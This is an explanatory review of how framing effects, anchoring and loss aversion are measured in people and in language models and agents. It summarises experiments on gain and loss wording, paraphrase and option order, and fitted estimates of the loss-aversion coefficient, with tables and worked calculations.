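# Framing, anchoring and loss aversion in the choices of language-model agents

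## Framing, loss aversion and anchoring, and how they are measured

Describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain can change which option people choose (a framing effect). People usually give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size (loss aversion), and they shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen (anchoring). Psychologists have measured these effects in people since the 1970s. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then to agents, which are language models that shop, trade or bargain on someone's behalf.

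The standard example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the sure option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, now described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

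Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two versions offer the same options. The framing gap is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording, which here is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points.

A person can rationally prefer either the sure option or the gamble, but switching between them when only the wording changes is inconsistent. Theories of rational choice represent an option as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. That list is identical under both wordings, so no attitude to risk can produce both majorities. The switch violates the rule that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice, which Tversky and Kahneman called invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They thought the rule so basic that theorists mostly assume it without stating it. When they showed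 both versions to the same people and discussed the conflict, many wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent.

Inconsistency of this kind can cost money. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 students made two choices presented together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, these two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two less popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Still, 73% of the students chose the worse pair, and 3% chose the better one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

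The two versions of the disease problem may not be equivalent to the people reading them. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. For that reader, the two versions describe different options, and switching between them isn't inconsistent. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, an early test of prospect theory on language models, reports that the psychologist David Mandel found the effect largely disappears once experimenters account for how people interpret such numbers. The same doubt applies to results from any model given the problem in its original wording.

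### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people value changes from a reference point rather than their final position. The reference point is often what a person has now. Outcomes above it are gains and outcomes below it are losses. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

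To measure the curve, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. They mainly measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a person finds exactly as good as given gambles, and inferred them from choices instead of asking for them directly. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts, and the estimate was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, below its average payoff of $50. An even chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $42, so the same students who avoided risk for gains accepted it for losses.

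The fitted function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25.

Both numbers are medians across the students. The exponent below 1 bends the curve, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains, so λ = 1 would mean no loss aversion.

A gamble with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25, so a chooser who cared only about the average would accept it. Under the fitted function, the gain is worth 150^0.88, about 82, and the loss −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129. Half of each gives 41 − 65, or roughly −24, so a chooser with this function refuses. This calculation leaves out the other half of prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities, but the distortion hardly matters for even chances, and with the 1992 weights the result is still about −24.

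The students' direct answers agree with the calculation. When asked how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, they gave a median of $202. The median was $61 for a possible loss of $25 and $280 for one of $150, so the required gain stayed at around twice the loss.

The estimate of 2.25 is a median from only 25 people. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists smaller reviews with lower estimates. A review of 33 studies of brand choice estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, and a review of 17 studies of financial lotteries estimated 1.31. These differences are large enough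 to change decisions. With the exponent held at 0.88, a person accepts the gamble above only if λ is below about 1.43, so a person at the pooled mean refuses it and a person at 1.31 takes it. A human λ of about 2 is a reasonable but rough benchmark for language models.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model "shows prospect theory" can mean that it has a reference point, that it weighs losses more than gains (loss aversion), or that wording can shift its reference point. The second and third effects both require a reference point, but neither implies the other. A model can also have a reference point and show neither effect, so each of the three claims needs its own test.

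Experimenters test for a reference point by changing the starting position while keeping the final outcomes fixed. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to imagine being $300 richer and then choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They told another group to imagine being $500 richer and then choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer, so people who considered only their final wealth would have chosen the same option in either group. However, 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 36% of the second.

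Measuring loss aversion requires gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss. In a choice among gains only, or among losses only, λ multiplies every option equally and drops out. The 1992 experiment tested this. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger prize, and they wanted about $62 more in prize money to accept the extra $30 of possible loss. When the experimenters added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything, the extra weight on losses disappeared and the students wanted only $29 more for the same $30 drop in the worse outcome.

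The disease problem tests whether wording can move the reference point, and it provides no evidence of loss aversion. The calculation here assumes that the exponent of 0.88, which comes from choices about money, also holds for lives. Under gain wording, the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, about 106, which is more than the gamble's value of a third of 600^0.88, about 93. Under loss wording, the reference point is no deaths. The 400 certain deaths have a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, about −439, which is worse than the gamble's −418. The gamble would still be better if the loss-aversion coefficient λ were 1 instead of 2.25, with values of about −195 for the sure option and −186 for the gamble. The reversal therefore comes from the curvature of the value function and the shift in reference point. If the value function were linear for gains and for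 losses, with λ still at 2.25, the two options would tie under either wording.

A model can have a large framing gap even when λ = 1, meaning it is not loss averse. A gap also does not prove that a reference point moved, because the model could be responding directly to the word "die" or repeating an answer from its training data.

### Anchoring

Anchoring affects estimates and can occur without gains or losses. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who saw 65 gave 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

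Moving towards the wheel's number is an error because a random spin carries no information about the answer. Moving towards an asking price or a colleague's guess may be sensible, since these carry some information.

Anchoring is usually measured with the anchoring index. *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* describes it as the median estimate of the high-anchor group minus that of the low-anchor group, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel study this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the median estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

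The index compares two anchored groups, so it does not measure where estimates would lie with no anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore added a calibration group who estimated each quantity without seeing any number, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. Setting anchors by percentile also makes questions comparable, because an anchor of 65 may be extreme for one quantity and unremarkable for another.

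People can also anchor on numbers they calculate themselves. In the 1974 work, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, written on a blackboard. The correct answer is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order, presumably because the first few multiplications gave the second group a smaller running total.

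### Putting the tests to a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Further training usually teaches it to answer questions. At each step, it assigns probabilities to possible next words or word fragments, and the software draws one from that distribution. A conversational model answers more or less at once, while a reasoning model has had extra training to work through a problem at length first. In some products, the user can switch this reasoning off. Either kind of model becomes an agent when software lets it take a series of actions, such as clicking, buying or sending offers, towards a goal that someone else has set. For example, the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated brokerage accounts (Marks and Vollberg, 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large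 language models*).

Testing a model is easier than testing a person in one way. A person who has answered one version of the disease problem remembers it when given the other, so there is good reason to use two groups. A model with no stored memory starts each conversation afresh, so an experimenter can give the same model both wordings as often as the budget allows. Repetition is necessary anyway, because the model's answers are drawn at random and can differ for the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

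In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) carefully measured framing with four scenarios modeled on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They ran every prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, each time in a new conversation. The choice rate is the share of runs that ended in the safe option. The framing gap is the choice rate under gain wording minus the choice rate under loss wording, as in studies with people.

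Two of their precautions guard against false gaps. They randomly labeled the safe option A or B on each run, so a model that always answered A would choose it about 50% of the time under both wordings and show a gap near zero, rather than appear cautious. They also wrote every scenario in both wordings. If they had compared an outbreak described as lives saved with a storm described as equipment lost, they could not have separated the effect of the wording from that of the topic.

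If a model's true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error on 30 runs is about 18 percentage points either way. Pooling the four scenarios gives 120 runs for each wording and reduces the margin to about 9 points. This margin covers only random variation in responses to those exact prompts, so a fifth scenario might produce a different gap.

The comparison with people is also less direct than the matching percentages make it seem. Marks and Vollberg call their 30 repetitions per condition "LLM-participants", but all 30 are draws from one model. Each has its own series of gambles, with the gamble shown as option A in half the trials, or as near to half as an odd number allows. If 72% of students take the sure option, roughly seven in ten people prefer it, but if one model takes it in 72% of runs, the model may be close to indifferent. Marks and Vollberg also requested a temperature of 0.5 for every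 model, but some reasoning models accept only their default, so the effective randomness may have differed between models.

Textbooks and papers have reprinted the disease problem for decades, so a model may have read both the question and the usual human answer. Payne avoided this by writing new scenarios, each with three options, which he ran 25 times per condition. But new scenarios can change the situation as well as the wording. In one of his, with two minutes left in a championship game, a coach's team is tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, so the coach in the loss version has good reason to gamble.

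Experiments on language models bear on three questions. The first is whether models depend on reference points as people do, so that losses weigh more than gains and wording can change a choice. The second is whether any such dependence persists when a model works as an agent, with a goal, a budget and many steps, instead of answering a single question from a psychology paper. The third is whether someone who controls the wording can profit from it, either by steering one purchase or by running a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the chooser with the same goods as at the start and less money.

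## Experiments that reword the same choice as a gain or a loss

Researchers first ran framing tests on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave it short scenarios from the psychology literature, and Chandramouli and Gernand report that its answers showed a framing effect. Suri, Slater and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). Their prompt described a medicine tried on 100 patients and asked how a hypothetical doctor would rate it from 1 to 7. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 runs when the prompt mentioned the 70 patients who improved, and 4 in all 11 when it mentioned the 30 who did not. People who read nearly the same prompts gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6.

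Psychologists call this attribute framing, because the wording changes how one feature of something looks. The disease problem uses risky-choice framing, in which the wording changes how a sure outcome compares with a gamble. The two can have opposite effects. Loss wording leads most people to gamble in the disease problem, whereas a negative description of a medicine only makes the medicine look worse. So a model that advises against a risky treatment after reading about its failure rate is not reproducing the risk-taking of Tversky and Kahneman's students.

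Suri and colleagues avoided the disease problem because ChatGPT might have memorised it. They had already seen its answer to another famous test change. In that test, people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake in their early trials, but it answered correctly the day after Suri posted about it on social media, perhaps because its developers had trained it further.

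### Gambles, with and without more to read

Chandramouli and Gernand used four scenarios, with 600 people at risk in one and 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 in the others. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was one in three in two scenarios and between 10% and 50% in the other two. They collected 11,519 choices from six models in November 2026.

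They also wanted to know whether wording matters less to a model that can read more before choosing. Each scenario came with seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case, and each card had a line about both options. A model could open none, or up to two, three or four. Their main comparison gave these framing gaps in percentage points:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
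|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do. They chose it in 83% to 100% of runs under gain wording, so the models differed mostly under loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 84% of runs under gain wording and 5% under loss wording.

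Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none, but the prompt format also changed. With cards, a model first chose which ones to read, then read them and answered, instead of answering immediately. From two cards to four, the format stayed the same, and the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

The cards also favoured the safe option. Most of the details they added, such as delays and side effects, counted against the gamble, and the models usually began the cards with reliability and the worst case. The models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could raise that rate only under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings would then shrink even if the models remained just as sensitive to the wording.

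Gemini's results fit this explanation. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in a regression over all versions of the scenarios, loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice (safe runs divided by risky ones) to about an eighth both with no cards and with four. GPT-4o-mini's results do not fit it, because under loss wording the model chose the safe option in 60% of runs with two cards but in only 34% with four, even though the four cards gave more arguments against the gamble.

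Chandramouli and Gernand treated gaps of up to 10 points as unimportant in practice. The gap was clearly smaller than 10 points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. Each student saw the outbreak and the fund in gain wording, then the storm and the wildfire in loss wording, and could open up to four cards each time. The framing gap was 19 points when students opened one card or none, −4 points when they opened two or three, and 6 points when they opened all four. The last two figures are not clearly different from zero. However, wording, topic and order all changed together, and the students chose how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of the earlier, gain-worded decisions and in 34% of the later, loss-worded ones. The results therefore cannot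 show that reading the cards reduced framing in people, and the 19-point gap is a poor benchmark for the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points.

All six models answered without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, but Chandramouli and Gernand switched that off, so its 27-point gap applies only to the model without reasoning. This matters because Ge and colleagues compared 20 models in 2026 and found that the wording of risky choices affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

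### Memorised answers, option order and paraphrase

With cards, almost all of the remaining framing gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario worded as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% for both models in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, neither model's gap was above 3 points at any card limit. This is roughly the pattern expected if the models were repeating the textbook answer to the disease problem, which the outbreak resembles, but the word "die" could also be the cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

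Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the other results. Without cards, every model still had a gap of at least 23 points when the only loss-worded scenarios were the storm and the wildfire, although the topics differed there as well as the wording. With cards, GPT-4o-mini's most extreme results came from the reserve fund, where it chose the safe option under loss wording in 19 of 90 runs, compared with 40 of 90 for the outbreak.

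In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave a classic framing problem and an edited version of it to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. The gain or loss wording barely changed its choices. In the classic problem, Jev took the sure option in all 500 runs under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording. In the edited problem, it took the sure option in all 1,000 runs.

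The probabilities moved much more. In the classic problem, loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average. Jev's reported confidence implies a rise from about 5% to just under 40%. That is still short of a majority, and Jev returns the option with the higher probability. If software had drawn answers at random from those probabilities, as a chatbot does at a temperature of 1, the framing gap would have been about 34 points instead of 3. The shift can also matter when the answer stays the same. For example, a customer-service program might handle a request automatically only when the probability is at least 80%, so a small change in wording could send the request to a person instead.

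In the edited problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 percentage points, the opposite of the human pattern. Memorisation would explain the contrast, since only the classic problem has a famous human answer to imitate. But there was only one problem of each kind, so any other difference between them could be responsible. The same researchers found a sharper contrast on the bank-teller test. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original, wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version, and wrong in 54% of runs across 30 further scenarios. A model's familiarity with a problem can therefore hide its errors as well as make it appear to err.

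The order of the options matters too. All 15 of Jev's risky choices came when the risky option was listed first. In another test, a choice between eliminating one small risk completely and preventing more harm overall, reversing the list cut the share choosing the more effective programme from 99.6% to 65.6%. An effect this large could be mistaken for a framing effect if the experimenter listed the options differently under the two wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand shuffled the options on every run, so order cannot explain the gaps they found.

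Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent. Pooled over all versions, the six gaps still ranged from 30 to 88 points. The effect therefore does not depend on one particular phrasing, but its size depends heavily on phrasing, so a single prompt is a poor measure of how sensitive a model is to framing.

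### Changing the story, then removing it

Payne wrote new scenarios to avoid memorised answers. Each offered a sure gain of 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, or a one-in-four chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same expected value. The loss versions mostly presented these points as losses prevented or territory secured. Payne ran the scenarios on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the share of answers across all five setups that took the sure option.

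| Scenario | Gain wording (%) | Loss wording (%) | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 | 8.0 | 80.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 | 42.3 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 | 24.2 | 30.4 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 | 15.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4 | 65.6 | −3.2 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 | −5.9 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 | −45.6 |

Payne argues that this spread rules out simple memorisation. A model that had only learned to "gamble when losing" would do so everywhere, but these models gambled less under loss wording when the subject was a career. This is a good argument against a memorised rule, but the gain and loss wording may not have caused the gaps, because the situations changed along with the words.

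The loss version of the career scenario describes widespread layoffs in a declining industry, which is a sensible reason to take a guaranteed job in a stable field. In the loss version of the border dispute, a foreign army has occupied land that rightfully belongs to the country, while in the gain version the dispute is an opportunity to extend control. Many people would accept more risk to recover their own territory than to acquire new territory. The facts also differ between versions of the championship game, where the coach is either tied or 15 points behind, and this scenario has the largest gap in answers. Payne states in the abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but the championship and career scenarios both changed answers more than any military scenario did.

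To test whether language was responsible for the bias, Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same payoffs in mathematical notation, with no story. o3 reported indifference between the options in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne required a choice, both models took the sure option in every valid run under both framings. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios, since it disappeared when that language was removed.

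The mathematical version may not have measured preferences. In the working that Payne quotes, o3 uses the value function V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the reference point, apparently because the problem supplied it. That function ranks options only by their average change. All three options average 0.5, so they tie wherever the reference point is, and "indifferent" is the correct answer to a maths exercise. Choosing the sure option then only breaks the tie. A more direct test would offer plain amounts of money without a story or a value function.

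### The same voting rules in two wordings

Framing can also work without any contrast between gains and losses. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person picks A or B. Anyone who picks A survives. Anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half of all voters pick B. One prompt describes what will happen to "you" after each choice. The other describes what will happen to the group if most people pick A, in which case those who picked B die, or if most people pick B, in which case everyone survives.

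The models picked B in 4.3% of runs with the individual wording and in 68.8% with the group wording. That share rose from 0% to 100% for models from the French company Mistral, but only from 25% to 35% for those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The two prompts give the same rules, except that the group wording does not cover an exact tie, but they emphasize different consequences. The individual wording omits that a majority for B would save everyone, and the group wording does not state outright that picking A is always safe. Part of the shift could occur because a model that answers at once may miss consequences it has to infer. The shift was much smaller in runs where the model displayed its reasoning, with the share picking B rising from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with 5.4% to 81.1% in the other runs. This comparison is only suggestive, because Wang and Zhang did not hold the mix of models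 fixed.

They also used only one pair of prompts, with no paraphrases, and always labeled the dangerous option B. Testing 82 models gives strong evidence about those two prompts but little about how models would respond to other wordings of the vote.

### Advice about a single risky step

People often ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with one thing rather than which of two gambles to take. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios that pose this kind of question about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will turn out well financially, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared in gain, loss and neutral wordings, with four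 different chances of success. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete sets of three wordings. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, which also had the largest gap with four cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. The recommendation reversed between yes and no in only 0.6% of the sets. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", so counting only full reversals would have missed them.

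Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts towards caution make up 92% of the total. In the disease problem, loss wording makes people more willing to gamble, so prospect theory's explanation of that problem does not fit here. These results look more like attribute framing, where mentioning failure makes a plan seem worse. Three annotators who did not know which wording had produced each answer also rated the answers given under loss wording as presenting more risk, at 3.51 on a five-point scale against 3.24 for gain wording.

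It is less clear that these changes are mistakes. The startup prompt leaves out how much the investment might return and how the person feels about risk, so "uncertain" is a defensible answer. Someone who brings up the chance of failure may also be hinting at doubts, and a human adviser might respond to the hint. Still, a person who happened to read a failure rate instead of a success rate would get different advice for no good reason.

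Zhang and colleagues tested whether paraphrase or random variation could explain the effect, using three of the models and 32 of the scenarios. When they rewrote the prompts in a conversational style, the rate of changed recommendations went from 36.8% to 34.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Repeating an identical conversational prompt changed the recommendation only 7.1% of the time. But the average may hide instability in individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation 32.6% of the time on the full set of scenarios and 14.1% of the time in the conversational test, which also used fewer scenarios.

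### Supplying the missing half

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, probability canonicalization, rewrites the prompt before the model reads it. Whichever probability the user gave, the new sentence states both a 60% chance that the step will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it will not. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which repeated runs disagree.

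The method nearly guarantees that result. It turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so only random variation can make the model's answers differ. The remedy is still useful, because a user's phrasing no longer affects the advice. But the experiment does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording. The new sentence always gives the chance of success first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether giving the chance of failure first would change the advice.

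Another instruction left the original wording in place and told the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them, whatever the phrasing. This tests the model because the two prompts still differ. The instruction lowered the rate only to 22.8%.

CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) found a similar ranking of remedies in financial work. James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi, who wrote the study for this professional body of investment analysts, sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts across 10 investment scenarios. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) describes one case where the same client figures appeared as either 77% retention or 23% churn. Wording most strongly and consistently affected judgements of client retention and of drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its peak.

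Explaining framing bias to the models in the prompt did little. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative view helped most. A separate model that detected and rewrote slanted prompts also helped in most tests, though its success varied with the scenario and how much the models reasoned. Zhang and colleagues' instruction may have worked better than a plain explanation because it gave the model a calculation to do.

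Part of the information cards' effect may also have come from showing both descriptions at once, since the card on benefits described what each option would save and the card on the worst case described what it would lose. All of these remedies need a person or program to spot a one-sided description and supply the other side before the model answers. This is easy when a user types one question with one probability in it, but harder when an agent collects its own information over a long trading assignment, because one-sided descriptions can arrive at any step.

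## Estimates of loss aversion from gambles, prices and auctions

Experimenters estimate λ by offering a model gambles that it could win or lose, then finding the value that best fits its choices.

### From choices to a value of λ

The most direct method uses a grid of coin flips. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several freely downloadable models on gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, each from $5 to $14 in $1 steps. The model accepted or refused each gamble. If money has linear value, a chooser with λ = 1 accepts the 45 of the 100 gambles in which the gain exceeds the loss, and is indifferent to the 10 in which they are equal. A chooser with λ = 2.25, the 1992 human estimate, accepts only four: a loss of $5 against a gain of $12, $13 or $14, and a loss of $6 against a gain of $14.

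A model's answers vary from run to run, so Tak and colleagues fitted a curve to the probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G × gain + β_L × loss)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β_G measures how strongly each extra dollar of gain raises the probability of acceptance, β_L measures how strongly each extra dollar of loss lowers it, and λ is −β_L/β_G. The constant β₀ accounts for any general reluctance to gamble, which would otherwise look like loss aversion.

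This method gave a λ close to 1 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models from Alibaba, when they reasoned before answering. The fits were unstable for several models that answered without reasoning. In some cases β_L was above zero, meaning that larger losses made the model more likely to accept the gamble. These models' choices can't be used to measure loss aversion, because the models apparently did not interpret the gamble correctly.

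The other common method, also used in the 1992 experiment, has a model choose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts. The point where the model switches between the gamble and the sure amount gives the gamble's certainty equivalent. The experimenter collects certainty equivalents for many gambles, then finds the curvature, probability weights and λ that together reproduce them best.

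### Why choices among losses cannot identify λ

Estimates from individual choices also need a rule for inconsistency, since a model that slightly prefers one option will not pick it every time. The usual rule is

P(gamble) = σ(μ × [value of gamble − value of sure option])

where μ measures consistency. When μ is large, the model almost always picks the option it values more. When μ is near zero, it picks almost at random.

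Suppose that two models value money linearly. Model A does not weigh losses more than gains and is fairly consistent (λ = 1, μ = 2). Model B gives losses double weight and is less consistent (λ = 2, μ = 1). They would take the gamble at these rates:

| Choice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of losing £10 or nothing, against a sure loss of £4 | 12% | 12% |
| Even chance of winning £10 or losing £8, against nothing | 88% | 5% |

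When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both options, so only the product of λ and μ affects the choice. That product is 2 for both models, so no number of loss-only choices can distinguish them, but the mixed gamble does.

Adding gain-only choices, which reveal μ without involving λ, solves the problem only if the model is equally consistent about gains and losses. Suppose a model picks the better option 88% of the time in the gain-only version of the first choice and 95% of the time in the loss-only version. The fit would give it a λ of 1.5, although neither version sets a gain against a loss. Marks and Vollberg describe this problem in their study of models' feelings and choices, and do not interpret λ when it comes from one type of choice alone.

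### Early estimates

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models lists of seven sure amounts, each offered in place of a gamble. Before fitting anything, they checked whether each model's answers had a single switching point. A model that accepts a sure $50 in place of a gamble but refuses a sure $60 has no certainty equivalent. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave valid answers more than 80% of the time, so they excluded the other seven models.

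The two remaining models showed weaker loss aversion than people. GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable when losses were involved, and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy called for. Telling GPT-4 to be loss averse did not reliably change its choices, but showing it one worked example did.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, used lists in which both options were gambles and recorded the row where a model switched between them. Each switch gives two inequalities: option A must be worth more in the last row before the switch, and option B must be worth more in the next. Two lists containing only gains narrowed down the curvature and the probability weighting. A third list, with possible losses, then narrowed down λ, and the estimate was the midpoint of the remaining range. They ran each model 300 times without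 a persona, then again with personas that specified features such as age, education and marital status. The average estimates of λ were:

| Model | No persona | Randomly assigned personas | Personas matching real populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.33 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.32 | 2.60 | 2.17 |

Claude's 6.32 would make it far more loss averse than most people, but estimates from individual runs ranged from 2.97 to 9.16, and the average fell by more than half once the prompt described a person. This makes it hard to treat 6.32 as a stable trait of the model. Jia and colleagues also treated every run as a separate person with fixed preferences and included no μ, so they counted a random switch as a preference. The comparison with people depends on the benchmark. The study's human sample has a mean of 3.47, well above the pooled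 estimate of about 2, so Gemini without a persona is less loss averse than the sample but slightly more loss averse than the pooled estimate.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) reports much lower estimates for two small models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each model role-played 400 invented investors. The exponents in this table describe curvature, and an exponent of 1 means that value is proportional to the amount of money.

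| Investor | Llama, gain exponent | Llama, loss exponent | Llama, λ | OLMo, λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Women | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Aged 20–30 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| Aged 30–40 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.03 |
| Aged 40–50 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Aged 50–60 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

OLMo's exponents were all within 0.01 of 1, so it appears to have chosen by average payoff whoever it was playing. Llama appears to give losses about half as much weight as gains. However, the prompt told both models to start by accepting sure amounts and to switch to refusing exactly once. Ross and colleagues used a single switching point to screen out models that did not understand the task, but a model that is told to switch once can do so without understanding the gamble.

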